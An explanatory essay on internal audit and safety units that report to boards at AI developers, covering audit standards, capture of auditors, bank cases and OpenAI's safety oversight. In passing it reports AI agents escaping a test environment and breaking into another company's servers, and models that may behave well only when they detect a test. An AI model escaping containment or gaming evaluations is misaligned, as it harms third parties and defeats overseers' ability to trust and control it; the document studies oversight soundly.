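# Internal safety and audit units that report to the board, and how disputes over material findings are settled

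## What an independent internal unit is and why boards want one

A board of directors oversees a company and can replace its chief executive. Management, meaning the chief executive and the other executives, runs the company day to day, and nearly every employee answers to it. An independent internal unit is a safety or audit team that reports mainly to the board instead. Its members examine how the company handles risk and tell the directors what they find.

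The most familiar form of independent internal unit is internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) dates the discipline to the 1930s and describes it as standard today in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) was among the first papers to argue that the companies building the most capable AI models should have an internal audit function too.

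### The board's problem

Directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but most of them are badly placed to do it. Non-executive directors, who have no management job at the company, work part-time, and some sit on several boards at once. But according to legal commentary from Chambers, they have the same duties as executive directors, and a director who never asked the right question may share responsibility for the breach that followed. Most of what non-executive directors know about the company comes from the executives they oversee, who may tell them what they seem to want to hear.

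Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal hands a job to an agent, who then knows more than the principal about how the job is going and may not want quite the same things. For example, a homeowner pays for deep foundations, but only the builder sees the trench before the concrete goes in. In a company, the board is the principal and management is the agent.

A board can be misinformed even when nobody lies. At an AI developer, the people who build a model often test it too, and Schuett notes that researchers who want to ship quickly may play down a worrying result without noticing. Managers then summarise the result for their own managers, and can easily leave out doubts at each step.

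Giving the board more documents does little to close the information gap. Board Agenda (2026), a governance magazine, describes a chair who received thousands of pages of audit committee material and still relied on conversations with executives, the agents the board oversees, to work out what mattered. This dependence can also make directors timid. FM magazine's *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight* links the information gap to greater deference towards the chief executive.

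The best-known case in AI is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several directors then had to resign after an outcry inside and outside the company. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information and lied to them. Schuett cites the episode as a warning about what can happen when a board lacks information, but concedes that it is hard to tell what an internal audit function would have changed. That seems right, because auditors could have told the directors whether the company's risk reports were sound, but a breakdown of trust in one executive is a different problem.

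Some evidence links better reporting to boards with better results. *The Importance of Directors' Information Access*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, uses proprietary data on what boards receive. Boards got fuller and more frequent risk reports when more of their directors were independent and when the chair was not an executive. Fuller reporting also went with lower risk and better performance at the firm later on. This is a correlation, and well-run firms may simply report more fully and also perform better. Still, the link with independent directors suggests that what reaches a board depends partly on who has the standing to ask for it.

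*Accountability processes in boardrooms* (2016) argues that a difference in knowledge between managers and non-executive directors is necessary for an effective board. The argument has some merit, because directors who knew everything that management knows would be close to doing management's job and would lose the distance that lets them judge it. Closing the gap entirely is therefore probably the wrong aim, but a board can use a second source of information that does not pass through management.

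### What "internal audit" means

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets the profession's standards, describes internal auditing in its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) as an "independent, objective assurance and advisory service" that evaluates and improves an organisation's governance, risk management and controls. A control is any action taken to manage a risk, such as locking a door or requiring two people to approve a release. Assurance is an evidence-backed statement to the board about whether these arrangements work.

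The standards define a finding as a gap between the criteria and the actual condition of whatever the auditors are examining, so there can be no finding without a stated criterion. An auditor's general unease about a model is not enough, even if it turns out to be well founded. At an AI developer, the criterion would often come from the safety framework, the company's published rules for testing models and for the safeguards required at each level of danger. For example, if the framework requires a complete set of tests on biological weapons before every release, and the company releases a model with the tests half done, that is a finding.

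Outside corporate governance, people use "internal audit" more loosely, for any audit that a company does in-house. Engineers who check their own company's image classifier for bias are doing an internal audit in this sense. Schuett distinguishes this from internal audit in the technical sense, which covers the company's risk management, exists to give the board assurance, and sits outside management's chain of command. The engineers may meet none of these conditions.

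The word "internal" also misleads because a company can hire an outside firm to do some or all of its internal audit work. The IIA's standards apply to that firm just as they would to employees. Whether work counts as internal audit depends more on whom the people doing it report to than on who employs them, so work by a company's own engineers may not qualify.

What would such auditors look at inside an AI developer? Gomez and colleagues sort the possible work into layers:

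- **Model:** whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model really does, and whether filters block harmful outputs when someone is trying to get past them.
- **System:** whether access controls, logging, monitoring and the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) work in live use.
- **Governance:** who can approve a release, who can override a safeguard, and how an unresolved worry reaches someone with the power to act.

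They judge model audits to be the most direct check on danger but also the most expensive, with results that go out of date fastest because models and ways of attacking them keep changing. Governance audits are cheaper and stay current longer, but they reveal less about what any particular model can do. A board that paid only for governance audits could learn that the release committee met on schedule but not whether it had good test results.

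### The three lines

Companies commonly divide this work using the Three Lines Model. Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms already had "three lines of defence", according to *The Three Lines in 2026* by Protecht, which sells risk-management software. The IIA published its own version in 2013. It dropped the word "defence" in 2020, reasoning that businesses also need to take risks, and revised the text again in July 2026 without changing the basic structure.

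Suppose a developer is about to release a new model. The team that trains it is the first line, which does the work, owns the risk and runs the everyday safeguards. A safety team is the second line. It tests, for example, whether the model could help someone break into a computer network, and challenges the training team when the results look bad. Both teams are part of management, so the safety team ultimately reports to the chief executive, who wants the release. The internal auditors are the third line. They report to the board and check whether the safety team challenges the training team effectively.

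They can do this without repeating every test. Schuett lists several ways a developer's testing might fail, and auditors can look into each. The safety team may never have tested for a certain capability, so auditors can examine how it chose its tests and compare the list with what other developers run. Laboratory results may be a poor guide to behaviour in the world, so auditors can try to predict later results from early ones and check how accurate the predictions are. If the model's builders ran the tests themselves, auditors can sit in when the teams discuss the results and question convenient interpretations. A model might also behave well only because it detects a test, which auditors with enough technical skill could investigate directly.

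Much of the rest is interviews and documents. Suppose the records show that the safety team objected to four releases in a row and that every one went ahead on schedule, unchanged. The auditors can report that the team's challenges have no visible effect without deciding whether the objections were correct. The board would be unlikely to learn this from either of the teams involved. Schuett gives a reason to expect such problems. Safety frameworks contain commitments to pause development if safeguards are inadequate, but a pause is extremely costly, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate.

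Critics of the Three Lines Model raise complaints that bear on AI developers in particular. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, Norman Marks objects that the 2026 wording defines the second line so broadly (expertise, support, monitoring and challenge) that almost any department fits. An information security team, for example, designs controls, which is first-line work, but also challenges other people's controls. Marks doubts that the model changes any decision a board makes, and recalls IIA leaders explaining in 2013 that they had never meant companies to adopt it as a template. The Society for Corporate Governance was milder in its comments on the draft. It urged the IIA to keep the model conceptual and avoid wording that companies might read as prescriptive, as Morrison (2026) reports in *Society Submits Comment Letter on Draft Update to the Three Lines Model*.

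A safety team at an AI developer could easily straddle the lines in the way Marks describes. If the same people train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then measure how often it refuses, they are evaluating their own work. But this overlap is within management. An independent unit depends only on the much sharper boundary between teams that answer to management and a team that answers to the board.

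### The chief risk officer and the chief audit executive

A chief risk officer is the most senior executive responsible for managing risk, and tells the board how much risk the company is taking. A chief audit executive leads the internal audit function and tells the board how reliable the chief risk officer's report is.

If the chief risk officer of an AI developer reported a low risk of a new model helping amateurs make a pathogen, a good chief audit executive would address the testing method rather than offer a rival estimate. The audit executive might point out that the testers were the model's own developers, or that they gave up after one attempt to get past the safeguards. The risk might still be low, but the directors would now know that the report gives them little reason to think so.

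Companies do not always separate risk management from internal audit. The July 2026 versions of the IIA's *Statements of Position* allow a chief audit executive to take on second-line responsibilities if the company puts safeguards in place, and Protecht describes firms in which the whole risk department reports to the head of audit. This arrangement saves money in a small company, but the board then gets the risk report and an opinion on its quality from the same person.

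### Units that look similar

Internal auditors cannot stop a release. They give assurance and advice without taking on management responsibility or decision-making authority, according to the summary of the 2026 model in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026). This can look like a weakness in a field where a bad release may be hard to reverse, and some people would prefer a safety unit that can block one.

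A veto makes its holder a decision-maker. A unit that could have blocked a model and chose not to has in effect approved it, and now has a stake in that decision having been right. Such a unit may still report to the board, which makes it independent in the broad sense, but the board would need somebody else to check its judgement. A company choosing between a unit with a veto and one without is trading speed in an emergency against detachment afterwards, though it can have both kinds of unit.

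A committee of directors is also different from an internal unit. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, reported that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gained the authority to delay launches in 2024, when Altman left it. The OpenAI Foundation describes the committee's role as governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. The committee can delay a launch, but its members, like the rest of the board, still need someone to tell them when they should.

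Directors might also want personal staff to help them get through the thousands of pages of board papers and draft hard questions. But an aide who works from the papers management supplies won't see what those papers leave out. Internal auditors have a mandate from the whole board, and the IIA treats their direct reporting line to the board as the source of their authority, which includes free access to records, staff and premises.

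Embedded assessors are outsiders who evaluate an AI company's work from inside, on terms the company sets. When OpenAI announced its programme in November 2026, the researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

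### Two questions

The IIA, whose members would staff many independent units at AI developers, accepts that not every organisation is obliged to have internal audit. Schuett expects such a unit to catch ineffective risk management, give directors a more accurate picture, and offer whistleblowers someone to approach outside management, but also warns that audit adds friction, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on the auditors' ability to spot problems. The case for a unit therefore depends on whether it finds things management would have missed, and on how much it burdens the rest of the firm.

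The other question, who decides whether a finding is material, arises only once a unit exists. A finding is material if it is important enough that it could change a decision by the people who rely on the report, though accounting and securities law have their own tests. Suppose the auditors find that the safety team left a whole category of cyberattack out of its tests, and management agrees that the gap is real but says it is too small to matter. Management has an interest in the answer. The auditors may also have an interest, since important findings can raise their department's standing, and they have no authority to make decisions for the company. The decision therefore falls to the board, even though its part-time directors wanted auditors because they could not judge such things themselves.

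## How independence from management is secured and how it is lost

Auditors who report to the board still work among the executives they audit. Management approves their expenses and may give them their next job. This can lead to what is usually called capture, in which an audit team keeps its formal reporting line to the directors but slowly stops telling them anything that would embarrass the chief executive.

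### Two reporting lines

The IIA splits the chief audit executive's reporting in two. Functional reporting goes to the board and covers the audit unit's mandate, plan and budget, and who leads it. Administrative reporting goes to an executive and covers daily matters such as expenses and personnel paperwork.

The IIA recommends that the chief audit executive report administratively to the chief executive, because the audit head needs enough standing inside the company to get into the right meetings and argue with senior people. Reporting to a lower-ranking executive creates a conflict of interest. If the chief audit executive reports to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury, which that officer runs, the IIA counts this as a possible impairment of independence. The equivalent at an AI developer would be an audit head who reports to the head of research and audits the research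 division's safety tests.

Heads of internal audit now normally report to the board, at least in North America. In the Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), a survey of 373 audit heads, 85% reported functionally to a board, an audit committee or a similar body. The figure was 95% both in financial services and in other listed companies. But in most of those other listed companies, audit heads report administratively to the chief financial officer, which the IIA accepts only with safeguards.

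### The safeguards and their weak points

**Appointment and dismissal.** Under the IIA's standards, the board authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, and management only gives its opinion. In practice, boards do not always have this power. In a 2015 global survey of internal auditors, analysed in Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure*, about 72% of audit heads reported functionally to a board or audit committee, but only 65% said such a body made the final decision on their appointment. Some therefore presumably reported to directors who could not protect their jobs.

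A board with the final say over who heads internal audit may still see little of how the decision is made. The chief executive can present only one candidate for approval. A company can also remove an auditor discreetly, by reorganising the post away or offering a generous package to leave. Miller, who interviewed audit heads about political pressure, lists both methods and cites an audit head who was threatened with the loss of future job opportunities for continuing an audit. A director who approves a reorganisation may not realise that it removes someone who was about to deliver a critical report.

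The IIA's protections are weakest on pay. The board provides "input" to senior management on the chief audit executive's performance review and pay, so management can still write the review. According to Rittenberg, boards and management each evaluated about half of audit heads worldwide, but in North America management evaluated 61% of them. Simon Nyazenga, an audit head in Zimbabwe whom Rittenberg quotes, says the audit committee usually accepts the review management has written.

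A board could set internal auditors' pay itself. This might not be enough at an AI developer that pays its staff partly in shares, because an auditor with a large shareholding gains if a product launch goes well and loses if an audit delays it. A fixed salary, or a bonus unconnected to the share price, would avoid this problem.

The board approves the budget, and the chief audit executive must tell it what work the team can't do if the money is short. After the vote, management can still leave the team short-staffed by not filling vacancies. The IIA treats a budget too small for the team's agreed duties as an impairment of independence. In the Internal Audit Foundation's survey, 19% of audit heads reported a budget cut in 2025, up from 11% a year earlier, and 30% called their funding insufficient. Most of these cuts were probably ordinary cost-saving, which makes the retaliatory ones hard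 to identify.

In the same survey, 59% of audit teams that described themselves as closely aligned with company strategy had sufficient funding, against 29% of teams that were only somewhat aligned. The Foundation concludes that audit heads should show how their work serves the strategy. This may be good advice, and auditors who study what matters to the company probably deserve more money. But if the strategy is to release the next model before a competitor does, an audit team that wants a bigger budget has a reason to examine the release less closely.

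The board approves an audit plan for the coming year. Management can most easily get around the board's approval by influencing the plan before the board sees it, since directors are unlikely to notice that an audit is missing if nobody proposed it. Management can also exploit later changes to the plan. Gomez and colleagues note that major AI models have been appearing roughly every 110 days, so a twelve-month plan will need frequent revision. The IIA requires the chief audit executive to report significant revisions to the board, which matters more at an AI developer than at a company whose risks change slowly. If executives could add and drop audits between board meetings, the plan in use by June could differ substantially from the one the board approved in January.

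An executive can obstruct the auditors' right of free access to records by delaying their requests, which works almost as well as refusing them. If the auditors ask for test logs in March and get them in May, after the company has released the model, no one has refused the request, but the logs come too late to affect the release. The IIA lists late information as a form of interference.

AI developers also have good reason to restrict access, since a leak of model weights could be disastrous. Gomez and colleagues suggest compromises, such as tiers of access and secure rooms where auditors can inspect material without taking it away. These could work well, though a lot depends on who judges each request. If a security chief who answers to the chief executive can turn the auditors down without anyone telling the board, management again controls what they see. Reporting every refusal to the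 board would take little effort.

The IIA wants the board to meet the chief audit executive without management at least once a year, and regards quarterly meetings as better. A fixed quarterly meeting lets the auditor raise a problem without alerting management. If private meetings happened only when something was wrong, asking for one would amount to an accusation.

The meeting's usefulness depends on the directors in it. Miller describes an executive who swayed the conclusion by giving the board a version of events before the chief audit executive could present the findings. Rittenberg reports cases in which the audit committee did not want to hear bad news, or was formally independent while the chair or chief executive dominated it.

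A chief audit executive's other jobs can undermine all these arrangements. In the Foundation's survey, 86% of chief audit executives had responsibilities outside audit, and about a third ran the company's risk management programme. If such a job is temporary, the IIA requires an independent third party to provide assurance over that area while the job lasts and for 12 months afterwards.

The safeguards are also weaker than they look. The IIA calls them "essential conditions", but a chief audit executive can agree with the board and management to omit one if they write down the reasons and what will compensate for it. An outside assessor has to check the audit function only once every five years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed.

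### Why an auditor might stay silent

The economist Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published in a journal in 1986) analyzes capture by adding a supervisor to the principal and agent of the standard theory and letting the supervisor and agent make a private deal. Here the board is the principal, management is the agent, and the auditor is the supervisor.

In the model, the agent's output *x* is the sum of effort *e* and a second quantity, *θ*, which measures how favourable the conditions are:

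*x* = *θ* + *e*

The agent knows *θ*, which can be high or low, but the principal sees only the output. Effort is unpleasant, and its cost to the agent is *g*(*e*), which rises faster the harder the agent works. Suppose that the principal expects effort *e*<sub>L</sub> from an agent in bad conditions. An agent in good conditions can pretend that they are bad, produce the same output and work less. If the gap between good and bad conditions is *d*, the saving is:

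*R* = *g*(*e*<sub>L</sub>) − *g*(*e*<sub>L</sub> − *d*)

Economists call *R* an information rent, because the agent earns it purely by knowing something that the principal doesn't.

The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the true conditions and sometimes finds nothing. Tirole assumes that the supervisor can hide proof but cannot forge it. If the supervisor shows that conditions were good, the agent loses *R*, so the agent would pay anything up to *R* for silence. The principal can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor a reward *b* for producing the proof, but the reward must be at least as large as the bribe:

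*b* ≥ *R*

Real favours tend to lose value on the way. A pay rise or a good word with the next employer may be worth less to the auditor than it costs the executive. If each dollar that the executive spends is worth only *k* dollars to the auditor, with *k* between 0 and 1, a smaller reward is enough:

*b* ≥ *kR*

For example, suppose an executive will earn a $400,000 bonus if a gap in a model's safety tests stays out of the audit report. If favours lose half their value in reaching the auditor, the executive can offer at most $200,000 worth. The board then has to make honest reporting worth at least that much to the auditor. It could raise the reward for honest reporting, or make favours harder to deliver by removing management's control over the auditor's pay and promotion, which is the aim of the IIA's safeguards. It could also reduce the executive's incentive to hide the gap by tying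 less of the executive's pay to the launch. Companies that worry about captured auditors seem to discuss the auditors' reporting line much more than the executives' bonuses, though the incentive model gives equal reason to look at both.

Rewarding auditors for what they find is riskier in practice than in the model. In the model, proof is evidence that nobody can fake, but real audit findings involve judgement, and auditors paid per finding would probably report many minor ones. This is a good reason for boards to protect auditors from punishment instead of paying them by results.

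An auditor can also collude with management before there is any finding to suppress. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extended Tirole's model to let the agent pay the supervisor to stop monitoring. An auditor who never looked can truthfully tell the directors that nothing came up. In the model, the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Audits of AI models are expensive and need scarce specialists, so a board probably can't ignore it.

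Auditors can lose their independence without an ordinary bribe or even a conscious bargain. Rittenberg quotes Miryam Pena, a compliance officer, on auditors who smooth over findings because they want to be accepted as team players. In a small company whose staff believe strongly in its mission, that wish may be harder to resist than money.

### How often management leans on auditors

The best-known attempt to measure the pressure is *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), by Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor at the Wisconsin School of Business, and Patricia Miller, a partner at Deloitte. They surveyed 494 chief audit executives in North America, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *"Pervasive" pressure challenges internal audit's objectivity* (2015), and Miller's slides add 23 interviews and a focus group. The Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political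 Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015) gives the main results:

- Nearly 55% said that someone had directed them at least once to omit or modify an important finding.
- 49% said that someone had directed them not to audit a high-risk area.
- Nearly 32% said that someone had directed them to work in a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against another person.

The two figures are close, so an audit head is almost as likely to have encountered the kind of collusion Bac and Kucuksenel describe, or at least an attempt at it, as the more familiar kind.

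These numbers have limitations. They cover events that happened at least once, possibly many years earlier, and auditors with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Some of the incidents were honest disagreements about the facts, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that a conversation sometimes settled them. The survey also does not show how many auditors gave in. Experiments on what auditors choose to report to boards come closer to answering that question.

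The figure was lower in Rittenberg's worldwide data, which came from a separate survey of 14,518 internal auditors of all ranks. About 23% of respondents, and 29% of the chief audit executives among them, said someone had directed them to suppress or significantly change a valid finding. Another 11% of respondents preferred not to answer. The gap with the North American result is hard to interpret because the two surveys used different questions and samples. Pressure on findings is common by either estimate, and a board that has never heard of any at its own company should probably ask about it.

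Of the chief audit executives in the worldwide survey who had felt this pressure, 38% said it came from the chief executive, 24% from the chief financial officer, 12% from the board and 6% from the audit committee. Reporting to the board does not protect an auditor when the directors themselves want a finding removed.

Junior auditors, by contrast, most often named their own department as the source (44%). Rittenberg suggests that many had raised trivial issues or written them up badly, and that their managers were just editing. This is plausible, but a captured audit head who softened reports before anyone else saw them would produce the same answers. A board could compare a few first drafts with the final reports to see which was happening.

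Retaliation was mostly mild. About a third of auditors who answered a question about the consequences of standing their ground said that they or their team had been shut out of meetings, and 18% mentioned lost opportunities. Pay cuts and demotions were each reported by about 1%. The IIA's safeguards are strongest against formal punishments such as dismissal, but executives can leave auditors out of meetings without the board's permission. Miller describes an audit head who bypassed an executive to go to the board and was then shut out of important executive meetings.

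### A dismissal at HBOS and a penalty at Wells Fargo

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, until its chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in 2004. Moore told a parliamentary committee in February 2009 that he had lost his job for warning the board that the bank was growing too fast. His replacement came from sales and, according to Moore, had never managed risk. By the time Moore spoke publicly, a rival bank, Lloyds TSB, had rescued HBOS.

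HBOS disputed Moore's account. It had asked the accounting firm KPMG to investigate Moore's claims, and KPMG rejected them. But KPMG was also the bank's external auditor and could have lost a valuable client, which cast doubt on its independence. Crosby also denied the allegation, though he resigned as deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator the week Moore's evidence became public. In 2013 a parliamentary commission concluded that HBOS's central risk function had lacked the authority to restrain the rest of the bank.

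Moore's firing does not fully explain why HBOS failed. Much of his concern was with how the bank sold products to ordinary customers, while the worst losses came from lending to companies. He was a second-line risk manager, not an internal auditor, so the chief executive could remove him in a way that the IIA's standards would not allow for a chief audit executive. Whichever account of the dismissal is right, the case illustrates well why the appointment safeguard exists.

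Unlike Moore, David Julian, the chief auditor of the American bank Wells Fargo, had a reporting line to the board. While he was in the job, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, brought charges against Julian and other former executives. It alleged that Julian's auditors had failed to properly detect and escalate the misconduct.

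Julian contested the charges before an administrative judge, who in 2022 recommended a $7 million penalty. The OCC imposed that amount in January 2025. Federal law gives Julian the right to challenge the order in an appeals court. Because the OCC both brought the case and made the final agency decision, a court's review would carry more weight than another review by the agency.

The OCC's findings alone don't prove capture. Auditors can miss a scandal because they planned poorly or trusted the second line too much, without anyone pressuring them. To the board, such a failure looks much like capture. Wells Fargo's audit function had the right reporting line, but it did not give the directors a timely warning about the bank's biggest problem. The penalty at least makes collusion harder in Tirole's analysis, because an auditor who expects personal liability for staying quiet will need a larger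 favour to do it.

### The OpenAI dismissals

AI developers have no comparable record of independent units under pressure. The nearest case involves safety employees who did not report to the board. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's main technical contact at the company.

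In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies that they published on 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within the norms of their jobs. Tomek Korbak was the contact for METR, and the letter describes close communication with outside investigators as essential to that work. Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and says he discussed this with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked for that access to be removed, and reported it within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. They also deny leaking to the press, and say nobody ever raised with them a rumoured allegation about a board-level memo. They warn that the dismissals have made their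 former colleagues afraid to speak.

In a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that he was being dismissed. He says the only reason he got was how he had communicated with METR, and that nobody put anything in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think.

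Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces OpenAI's account of the firings. The company says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter describes. It says the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that it forgives good-faith mistakes, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not say what the breach was, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

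Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers' account is detailed, but they have strong reason to present their conduct favorably, and OpenAI's contains almost nothing that anyone could check. A company may also have good reason to dismiss safety staff who mishandle secrets, since the outside collaboration that the letter defends depends on people being careful with them.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni worked in ordinary safety teams under management. Balesni's contact with board members gave him no formal protection. The letter reached the oversight committee only after all three had lost their jobs. The IIA's safeguards might have helped them less than one would expect, because the board controls the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive but not of the staff below. If the researchers had been junior members of an independent unit, they would have depended on its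 head to defend them. To close this gap, a board could require the company to give it written reasons before dismissing anyone in the unit. The public might still learn nothing, but the directors could judge the case before it was too late to reverse the decision. Whistleblower law cannot guarantee this because its remedies come after the event.

### How far outside auditors help

If employees are so easy to lean on, a company could hire its auditors from outside. Gomez and colleagues compare an in-house team, a fully outsourced one, and a co-sourced arrangement, in which an internal chief audit executive runs the work and brings in outside specialists for parts of it. They rate how serious each kind of risk is:

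| Arrangement | Doubts about independence | Lack of expertise | Leaks of sensitive information | Cost and inflexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Co-sourced | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Outsourced | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

They favour co-sourcing, which combines an in-house audit team with outside auditors. An in-house team knows the company and can handle secrets safely, but outsiders may doubt its independence. It may also have to recruit from the technical teams, and somebody who designed a safeguard last year shouldn't audit it this year. An outsourced team is quick to set up and experienced in audit, but the company must either send sensitive material outside or withhold it and get a weaker audit. The British bank Monzo moved gradually from outsourced to mostly in-house audit between 2018 and 2024, so a young company needn't treat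 its first choice as permanent.

Doubts about the independence of outsourced auditors seem to deserve a higher rating than they received. Gomez and colleagues themselves warn about firms that also sell consulting or software to the company they audit. In Tirole's terms, an outside firm can receive favours more easily than an employee can, because a renewed contract is legal, valuable and normal. KPMG's review of Moore's claims at HBOS raised this doubt. Outsourcing can also be a punishment. Rittenberg's respondents listed having their whole department outsourced among the consequences of refusing to change a finding.

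Co-sourcing protects the board better, mainly because two parties would have to stay quiet about a softened finding instead of one. If the chief audit executive wants to soften a finding, the outside specialists who made it will know, and they have reputations with other clients to protect. This works only if the specialists see real evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, it relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions rather than on direct inspection of the sensitive evidence, according to Gomez and colleagues. That kept the evidence confidential, but reviewers who rely on a company's answers can catch a weak argument more easily than a false answer.

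Most safeguards for employees have an equivalent in an outside firm's contract. The board can choose the firm, set the fee, and decide whether to renew. It can also bar the firm from selling other services to management, and require the specialists' own report as well as the chief audit executive's summary. If the chief executive makes these decisions instead, hiring outsiders gives the board little protection. The IIA holds that the board remains responsible for overseeing internal audit whoever does the work.

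## What AI developers have in place and what the law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic both have people above their executives who hold unusual powers over safety. But neither company appears to have publicly described a team of employees who check its AI safety work and report to those people. European and American rules require developers to state who manages the most serious risks, but mostly let them decide whether to have an internal audit function.

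A company may have a team that it has never described. Private companies rarely publish organisation charts, and board papers are confidential.

### How a finding travels at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether to release a model. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

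A finding about such a model goes through four stages:

1. Staff test the model and write up what it can do. If it crosses a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or judge the safeguards too weak and suggest better ones.
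3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and require reports from management. The board can reverse the decision.

The first three stages happen inside management. Management appoints the advisory group's chair and members, and can renew the members' one-year terms. Leaders can decide without the group, because the framework explicitly denies it the power to "filibuster". When the group wants changes, it tries to keep them as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is sensible for an advisory body, but it means the group's advice already takes some account of disruption before the chief executive weighs it.

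Unlike the board's committee, the advisory group is not independent of the executives, so it is a second-line function. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to both bodies, on the grounds that both oversee safety.

OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the advisory group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. An internal auditor could compare these records with what leadership later did and tell the board how often the chief executive overruled the group. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published that number.

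The people who do the first stage may also have changed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The framework is out of date. Under its April 2025 version, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the framework specifies none. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had become the first to reach the Critical cyber threshold. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI had restarted its largest training run four days earlier without updating the framework, and accuses it of improvising Astra's safeguards.

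An internal auditor could have reported this as a finding, citing the framework as the criterion. Management could reasonably have replied that OpenAI had paused some of its training in August while it tightened security, and that it had listed protections for Astra, such as isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI had also announced that it was revising the document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. The auditor and management would then have disagreed over whether a late document matters if the safeguards exist. Under the framework, the chief executive would have settled the dispute unless the board stepped in.

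### What the board's committee can do

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has been independent of management and able to delay releases since September 2024. It shares oversight of model launches with the full board, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Its chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

The committee's position strengthened in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that builds and sells the models, and the two have separate boards with mostly the same directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments from OpenAI. The main safety commitments appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes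 review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025).

Under these agreements, the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require extra safeguards or stop a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee can therefore act on problems that the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover. If testers found that a model encouraged self-harm, for example, management could not refuse to act on the grounds that self-harm is outside the framework's three categories.

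The agreements also require the company's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. A director who voted against delaying a model because the delay would cost a billion dollars would be breaking this rule, but could usually find another reason for the same vote.

The memorandum with California also calls for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has never explained how broadly it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which decisions need approval. A release clearly needs it, but a decision to resume a risky test after an accident may not.

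Kolter, the committee's chair, sits only on the nonprofit's board but can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. Kolter also receives everything the company's directors regularly get, plus any additional safety information they receive. This prevents the company's directors from knowing more than Kolter does. This access is less useful if management leaves something out, because then neither board will have it.

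In November 2025, Kolter would not discuss whether the committee had ever delayed a release (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He later testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. He said it had also asked for more data before its final review on many other occasions, which delayed the model too, and that no one had pushed back.

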